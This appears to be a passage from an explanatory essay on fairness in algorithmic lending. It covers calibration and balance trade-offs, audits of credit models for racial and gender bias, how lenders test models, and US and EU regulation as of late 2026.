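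Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a similar conflict arises in almost all cases between calibration in each group and two kinds of balance. Balance requires the two groups to have the same average score among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. In the example, people who would repay score 91% on average in A and 82% in B, so the first kind of balance fails.

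A short calculation shows why the three conditions clash. Let p be a group's repayment rate, x the average score of those who would repay and y the average score of those who would default. If the model is calibrated, the group's average score equals its repayment rate:

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which is the same as p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y.

Group A's repayment rate, p, is 90%, so y must be 9 × (1 − x). Group B's is 80%, so y must be 4 × (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when x is 100% and y is zero, so the model must predict every outcome perfectly. Without perfect prediction, x and y can be the same in both groups only if the groups have the same repayment rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the groups' rates are close to equal.

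The theorem is about average scores, so true positive rates can still match at a particular cutoff, as they trivially do when the lender approves everyone. The proof applies to scores from any source. A loan officer who judged every applicant's risk correctly would face the same conflict, so the conflict is not a reason to prefer officers to models.

Better information can narrow the gap even if the lender keeps the same rule. Suppose new data let the model split the applicants with weak files into two-thirds who repay 95% of the time and one-third who repay 20%. The lender now approves the first set as well, and the true positive rates rise to 98.5% in A and 95% in B. The gap falls from 37 points to 3.5, and the model is still calibrated.

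### A blind model at an online lender

A model that never receives the applicant's group may fail even the calibration test. Coots and colleagues found such a failure when they audited an online platform's personal loans. They pooled each group's loans and calculated the lender's annual return on each pool, which is the interest rate at which the borrowers' payments would exactly repay the money lent. Accurate pricing should have made the returns about the same across groups.

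| Borrowers | Lender's annual return | Average rate charged | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.3% to 8.8% | 19.4% | 10.7% |
| Hispanic | 8.3% to 8.8% | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Black | 7.7% | 20.2% | 13.4% |
| Women | 9.1% | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| Men | 8.3% | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Relative to risk, the platform overcharged women and undercharged Black borrowers. Women paid almost the same average rate as men but defaulted less, while Black borrowers paid almost the same average rate as Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more.

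The researchers looked for the cause in the platform's risk model. The platform wouldn't share its risk scores, so they trained a substitute model on the same variables, without race or gender. The substitute underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. The researchers also considered whether Black borrowers and men might be better at turning down bad offers. When they simulated what would happen if every approved applicant accepted the loan they first asked for, the gaps in returns remained.

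More repayment data would not correct this kind of error, because retraining only fixes mistakes about people whom the model has the data to tell apart. Suppose 10% of borrowers with identical files belong to group B, and they default 14% of the time, while the rest default 10% of the time. A model without data on group membership will predict the average, 10.4%, for all of them, even after training on a million loans. If the lender charges the interest rate that breaks even at that average, it loses about $40 on each $1,000 loan to group B and earns about $4 on each of the others.

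Coots and colleagues then trained a second model that did use race and gender. It was calibrated for every group, but its overall accuracy was barely higher than the first model's (an AUC of 0.667, compared with 0.665). A lender that monitored only overall accuracy would have had almost no reason to look further. The table shows what Coots and colleagues predict would happen if the platform switched to the second model.

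| Applicants | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3 points lower | 0.8 points higher |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about 1 point higher | almost none |
| Women | 1.5 points higher | almost none |
| Men | 0.5 points lower | 0.3 points higher |

On a three-year loan of $8,668, the average for Black borrowers, an increase from 20.2% to 21% adds about $3.50 to the monthly payment.

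No American lender could legally switch to a model that uses race or sex in this way, because that is disparate treatment. Yet Coots and colleagues argue that the blind model's price gaps could count as disparate impact, because creditworthiness doesn't explain them. The CFPB's 2026 rule weakens that argument for personal loans, since under the rule ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact. The lender could look for other variables that remove the error, but nobody knows which ones would. Coots and colleagues suggest that groups may differ in how much help they can get from friends and family in a crisis, which is hard to record in a loan application.

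The audit may understate the gaps because the platform guessed race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names. It covers only prices, not refusals, and takes recorded default at face value. It also doesn't compare the model with loan officers, who might have made larger or smaller errors in setting the same applicants' rates.

### Two opposite biases in credit scores

Bakker and colleagues linked credit files to people's self-reported race in the census, so they could apply both tests to VantageScore 4.0 without guessing anyone's race. They compared people's 2016 scores with whether those people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt or bill over the next four years. These figures are for people born from 1978 to 1985.

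| Group | Fell seriously behind, among people who scored 650 | Average score of people who did not fall seriously behind |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 61% | 660 |
| Hispanic | 52% | 699 |
| White | 47% | 735 |
| Asian | 39% | 752 |

The middle column shows a test of calibration. Black people with a score of 650 got into trouble more often than white people with the same score, so the score was too generous to them relative to white people. The right-hand column shows a test of balance. Among people who stayed out of serious trouble, Black people had scored 75 points lower than white people, so in this sense the same scores were also too harsh on Black people.

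Correcting either bias would make the other worse. If the score could use race to predict default, the average gap between Black and white Americans would grow from 100 points to about 130, and reliable Black borrowers would score even lower. Raising Black borrowers' scores until reliable people in both groups had the same average would make a score of 650 predict risk even less accurately. Both biases could shrink at once only if the difference in missed payments between the two groups narrowed.

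Part of the 75-point gap probably reflects older missed payments, since the comparison covers only what happened after 2016. The Minneapolis Fed describes a stricter test from an earlier version of the paper, limited to people with perfect payment records both before and after they were scored. At age 25, Black people in this group scored more than 30 points lower than white people. The gap shrank by more than half by middle age, but some of it remained even after decades of perfect payment.

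The company behind VantageScore had reported that its score was equally accurate for every race, but it had used the racial make-up of each ZIP code in place of people's actual race. Bakker and colleagues got the same result with that method, but with individual data they found differences in accuracy that the ZIP codes had hidden. Lenders' own audits could miss such differences too, because lenders generally have to guess race when they audit loans other than mortgages.

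Blattner and Nelson also found no such bias, but they studied mortgage applicants rather than everyone with a credit file. Bakker and colleagues suggest that mortgage lenders may use extra information that offsets the error in the score. If so, a lender that automated its decisions using only the score would bring the error back. A different scoring formula would be unlikely to help, because the problem lies in what credit files contain. The researchers found similar patterns when they predicted missed payments with their own model.

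### Who gains from a more flexible model

Replacing a simple model with a more accurate one changes how much different borrowers pay, even if neither model uses race. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistical models with machine learning for predicting default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulation of how lenders would set prices with each kind of model, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them.

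Gaps between groups can remain even when predictions are accurate. For example, an older model might assign a 10% risk of default to 600 people from each of groups A and B. A new model then correctly separates them into people with a 7% risk and people with a 16% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new estimate of 7% | 480 | 320 |
| People with a new estimate of 16% | 120 | 280 |
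| Average break-even interest rate with the old model | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Average break-even interest rate with the new model | 9.8% | 12.9% |

Most people in both groups get a better rate, including 53% of group B. But B's average rate rises because more of its members turn out to be high-risk, and the safer members no longer subsidise them.

The same improvement can also increase approvals. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 9%, it rejects all 1,200 people under the old model but approves 480 from A and 320 from B under the new one. Fuster and colleagues found both effects in their simulations. Their VoxEU column explains that the unequal effects appear in the interest rates of people who get a mortgage, while machine learning benefits disadvantaged groups in decisions about who gets one. A researcher could therefore call the same technology better for minority borrowers after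 studying approvals, or worse after studying interest rates.

A flexible model could widen gaps in two ways. It could capture real patterns that a simpler model misses, such as a risk that rises steeply only when low income and high debt occur together. Or it could combine other variables into a proxy for an applicant's race and use that as a predictor. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the first effect, so stricter measures to keep race out of the model would have prevented only a small part of the widening.

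Albanesi and Vamossy reached a more hopeful conclusion because their model rated young and low-income borrowers as more creditworthy than a commercial credit score did. Fuster and colleagues instead compared different ways of predicting default from mortgage data. A lender that replaces a poor score has more errors to correct, and many of those errors had hurt disadvantaged people.

### What fair treatment requires

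Many economists would say that a lender is fair if it treats equal risks equally. Two applicants with a 5% risk of default should get the same loan at the same price, whichever group they belong to. The best argument for this view is that no group then pays for another group's defaults, as women at the online lender in effect paid for men's. Calibration, which means that a given score implies the same risk in every group, also has a practical benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without it, whoever uses the score has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

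An applicant's estimated risk depends on what information the lender uses. In the first example, a lender could ignore the files in group B and give all 1,000 people the group's average score, an 80% chance of repaying. That score is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of them do repay, but the lender would refuse them all, including the 400 with strong files. Calibration protects applicants only if the lender must also make good use of the information it can get.

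Another objection is that people often don't choose their risk. Bakker and colleagues compared people who had moved between counties at different ages as children. They estimate that the effect of growing up in different places accounts for at least half of the difference in missed payments between people from different hometowns. Adult income explains at most a tenth of this effect. A lender that prices risk accurately will therefore charge some people more because of where their parents lived. Defenders of equal treatment can reply that the lender didn't cause the disadvantage, and that cheap loans to people who are likely to default won't cure it. This is a reasonable limit on what one lender owes, but it leaves the disadvantage in place.

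American law leans towards a different view, that a fair lender ignores the applicant's group. People can't change their race, and many would find it insulting to pay more because of how others of their race have behaved. A ban on using race is also easier to enforce than a rule that allows it only when it improves accuracy, since a prejudiced lender could always claim to be improving accuracy. The loss in overall accuracy can be tiny, as the two AUC figures from the online lender show. At that lender, ignoring race also spared Black applicants higher prices and more refusals.

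But the same blindness made women pay more than their risk justified. Whether it helps or hurts a group depends on whether the model underestimates or overestimates that group's risk, and a lender can't know this without collecting or guessing the information the model isn't allowed to use. Because blindness doesn't consistently favour disadvantaged people, the case for it has to rest on the principle that nobody should be judged by their group. That principle is also hard to satisfy fully, because a model can reproduce bias against a group from other variables related to group membership, as Tenev's experiment with mortgage approvals showed.

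People who define fairness as equal access for those who would repay take the applicant's point of view. In the first example, 420 people in group B who would repay are refused loans because their files look like those of 180 others who would default. The 420 have done nothing to deserve this. Supporters of this definition argue that, although some mistakes are unavoidable, reliable people in one group should not be wrongly refused three times as often as those in another.

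The lender answers that it can't identify those 420 people in advance. To approve more of them, it must also approve some people who will default, and it usually needs a lower cutoff for one group. US law treats such a cutoff as disparate treatment when the groups are defined by race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the paper that proposed equal true positive rates as a standard of fairness, estimated the cost to the lender from American credit scores. It assumed that a lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default.

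| Rule | Share of the maximum possible profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable cutoff for each race | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equal approval rates among repayers and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

Equalizing true positive rates across groups cost this lender about 7% of its profit, while ignoring group membership cost it less than 1%. The 7% loss is much easier to bear than the loss in the invented example, where almost nobody had a risk near the cutoff. But the estimates leave out competition, which could make even a 7% loss hard for a single lender to sustain.

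Equal access can also harm borrowers. Suppose repaying a loan raises a credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The 422 extra borrowers in group B would then lose an average of 10 points each, since 70% of them would gain 50 and 30% would lose 150. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to simulate how the average scores of Black and white Americans would change as a bank approved more or fewer of them. The approval rate that was best for a group's scores differed from the one best for the bank. A rule that increases lending can therefore help a group up to a point and harm it beyond that.

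Equal access is still a useful standard for choosing what data to collect. A lender that finds a low true positive rate in one group can look for information, such as rent payments or cash flow, that helps distinguish applicants who are likely to repay from those who aren't. This keeps the model calibrated and doesn't require separate cutoffs for each group, although the new data would hurt some people in the group.

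## What leads a lender to look for bias and correct it

A lender has to decide to spend money on auditing forbearance, approving some applicants at random, and retraining on the results. Premise 7 is that lenders have reason to find and fix their errors.

### Competition and its limits

When the CFPB asked for comments on its 2026 rule, an industry group argued that lenders have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers and to identify policies that needlessly prevent this. In the earlier example, a lender that wrongly refuses group B gives up $222,000 in profit a month. A rival that judges the group correctly can earn that profit and use it to cut its rates. If the first lender overcharges group B instead of refusing it, the rival can win those customers with a better offer. Business should therefore move over time to lenders that make fewer mistakes.

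Some evidence fits this. Fintech lenders made more than half of the pandemic loans to Black-owned firms, which small banks had seldom served. But the government guaranteed those loans, so no lender had to risk money to learn who would repay. Where lenders bore the risk, large mistakes lasted for years. The British lender could have earned an estimated 21% more profit per applicant, and the Asian microlender would have earned 6.1% more without its officers' two biases.

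A lender that suspects a mistake may still not want to pay to test for it. In the same example, the lender thinks there is a 28% chance that group B's repayment rate is 92% rather than 88%, so it expects to lose about $6,900 on the 700 loans it approves at random. It hopes to recover this from later loans to the group. But rivals can see in credit files that the new borrowers are paying on time, and can start lending to similar people without running their own experiment. If competition then pushes the interest rate from 11.1% down to the break-even rate of 8.7%, borrowers gain but the lender that paid for the experiment doesn't.

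This problem is worse for small lenders. A lender that gets 10,000 applicants a month from group B would need a head start of three or four days over its rivals to cover its expected loss, while one that gets 500 would need more than two months.

Competition also does little for borrowers who don't compare offers. Suppose everyone has a 10% risk of default, so the break-even rate is 11.1%, and the lender adds two points for people who seem unlikely to look elsewhere. If these people make up 20% of group A and 60% of group B, group A pays an average of 0.4 points above break-even and group B pays 1.2. The lender earns $18 on each loan with the added two points. Because it has judged the risk correctly, it has no profit motive to change these rates.

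### Tests that work on a model but not on an officer

A lender that wants to look for bias can test a model far more thoroughly than it can test a loan officer. It can run an application through the model, change one entry, such as the neighbourhood, and run it again. An officer would remember the first version, and might behave better if he knew someone was checking. The lender can also repeat the test on all of last year's applications before using the model to decide any new ones.

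The test has limits. Changing the applicant's race has no effect on a model that never receives it, so the tester has to guess which other entries stand in for race. If the price changes with the neighbourhood, the lender still has to find out whether neighbourhood helps to predict default.

The lender can also search for a less discriminatory model, one that predicts about as well but produces smaller gaps between groups. Such models often exist because different sets of variables can predict default almost equally well. The simplest search, called drop-one, removes one variable at a time and retrains the model. This search can fail, as the following invented example shows.

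| Model | AUC | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.800 | 12 points |
| Without neighbourhood | 0.799 | 11 points |
| Without college | 0.799 | 11 points |
| Without either | 0.796 | 6 points |

Neighbourhood and college contain much of the same information about an applicant's group. When the lender removes one, the model relies more on the other, and the gap hardly changes. Drop-one testing removes only one variable at a time, so it can't show the effect of removing both. With 30 variables, it covers 30 of more than a billion possible combinations.

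The result also depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. A lender that accepts a 1% fall in AUC can use the last model in the table, while one that accepts no fall keeps the first. But a difference of 0.001 could easily be chance. An AUC of 0.8 measured on 10,000 loans, of which 1,000 defaulted, has a standard error of about 0.009. Comparing two models on the same loans is more precise, but not enough to rule out chance for a difference that small.

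Among thousands of candidate models, some will show small gaps between groups in the test data by luck, so the lender should check its choice on new applications. The lender also measures accuracy using approved loans and recorded defaults, and those records may have faults.

### How American lenders test their models

Few outsiders knew how lenders used these methods until Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model*. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a compliance team. Lenders typically rate each model by risk and review its variables, and some lenders group the variables into green, yellow and red lists. They usually also test the outcomes of models that approve or price loans, for example by calculating the ratio of two groups' approval rates. For loans other than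 mortgages, this test usually relies on guesses about applicants' race.

If the test finds a large enough gap, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model. Most participants said they mainly used drop-one, though one engineer called it an old method that no longer works. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

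One lawyer's institution compared the default rates a model predicted for each group with that group's past default rates. If the model didn't widen the past gap between groups, the institution considered the model low-risk. This test assumes that the past default records are unbiased, so a model trained on biased records would pass it.

The interviews suggest that profit alone does not lead lenders to test for bias. The same lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and worried more about examinations by regulators than about lawsuits. Federal examiners can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, whereas the agency that enforces employment discrimination law mostly responds to complaints. A participant who knew the insurance industry, where nobody required such tests, had not seen companies run them regularly.

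But compliance staff may not see every correction made for profit. An engineer who fixes a model because it rejects good customers may never describe the change as fair-lending work.

Even lenders that test for bias don't always act on the results. The fair-lending team only advises, and an executive can keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Some companies refused to give up any accuracy. One vendor thought this was inconsistent, because the same companies might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it.

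Lenders' fear of disparate treatment is another obstacle. Many withhold group data, and even test results, from the people who build the models. One engineer described colleagues who had to change a model but were not allowed to see what was wrong with it. Another institution gave its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but limited how often they could run it, because repeated runs might indirectly reveal the group data. These barriers can hide errors that show up only when somebody compares groups, such as the online lender's overcharging of women.

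The study included no small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their employers too favourably. It also didn't measure whether any of this work narrowed the gaps between groups. Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the federal rules changed.

### Federal law in December 2026

In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, and in April 2026 it adopted the proposal unchanged. It argued that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not mention the effects of a lender's actions. It also worried that liability for effects leads lenders to consider race and sex when they write their policies. Opponents replied that the proposal gave no example of a lender doing so.

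The new rule has applied since 21 July 2026. Four organisations sued in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, and the last written argument is due on 12 January 2027. The October lawsuit that Rouzer describes is before a different federal court, in Massachusetts. The change may not last, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact and, as one commenter on the rule pointed out, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has held that it does.

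Removing disparate impact takes away one reason for lenders to test for bias, though it does not ban testing. One commenter expected banks to keep their testing programmes because they still face claims under other laws. The plaintiffs suing over the change expect less testing. One of them, the National Fair Housing Alliance, says lenders will stop working with it on disparate impact, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) explains that two other plaintiffs sell statistical analysis and software. These companies have a financial interest in the case, but they also know what their customers buy.

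Black and colleagues cite a CFPB memo from before the rule, in which the regulator said it would not conduct bias examinations based solely on statistics. If the interviewees are right that examinations matter more than lawsuits, that decision may have had more effect than the rule.

Testing can also create evidence against the lender. Regulation B has long let lenders keep the results of some self-tests confidential if they correct the problems they find. But this protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as enquiries by people posing as customers. Lenders usually check a model for differences between groups by analysing their own loan files, so the results of those checks aren't protected.

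The 2026 rule also makes it harder to aim exploration at a disadvantaged group. Under the old rule, a company with a written plan and proof of need could set up a special purpose credit programme for people it would probably refuse under its usual standards, and could make race or sex a condition of entry. Such a programme could have supplied the missing repayment data. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as a shared characteristic for these programmes. The regulator also withdrew its guidance on them in June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). Lenders can still hold a lottery among all refused applicants.

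Outsiders will have less data for their own tests. In May the CFPB dropped prices and reasons for refusal from what lenders must report on small-business loans. Without the prices, a researcher can't check whether similar firms paid similar rates.

### State enforcement

States can still act against lending models. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on staff's discretionary decisions, the problem described in premise 2. One model also used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and keep written policies for governing them. This encourages the use of estimated group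 data for testing, but the settlement doesn't require Earnest to approve anyone as an experiment.

The case relied partly on the state's consumer protection law. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that every state has such a law, though seven exempt most lenders. Under the federal version, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. An applicant can hardly avoid an error in a model she can't inspect. But Gillis and colleagues find it unclear how a court would weigh her loss against the benefits to other borrowers, so lenders have little guidance on how much bias they must remove.

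New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that state officials have said the rule's provisions on automated decisions apply to lending. The association says that lenders must now pay to check their underwriting, pricing and servicing for uneven results. It also says that in home lending the rule requires lenders to prove that no less discriminatory method would have worked, which would give them a strong reason to search for one. The rule may also favour exploration, because wider access for underserved groups counts as a justification for a lender's policy.

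The association argues that the safest way to comply is to consider race in lending decisions, which federal law forbids. Some lenders partly avoid this conflict by building many models without group data, then using that data only to choose among them. The lawyers at one engineer's company accepted this method, but other companies consider it too risky.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more direct. It classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The company that develops such a system must examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. This applies especially to systems whose outputs affect their future inputs, as happens when a lender's refusals determine which repayments it sees. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. EU law already bans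 indirect discrimination by race or sex in services, but it does not impose such detailed duties to examine data.

The Act also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. American lenders have no equally explicit permission to use such data when building a model. But European developers still have to obtain the data, and the Act doesn't specify which gap between groups they should measure or how small it must be.

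The Act also doesn't require exploration, and another EU law limits it. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a lender may grant a loan only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. Someone with an 88% chance of repaying probably meets that standard, so a lender could still approve people just below its cutoff. Approving people at random from everyone it would otherwise refuse would be harder to defend.
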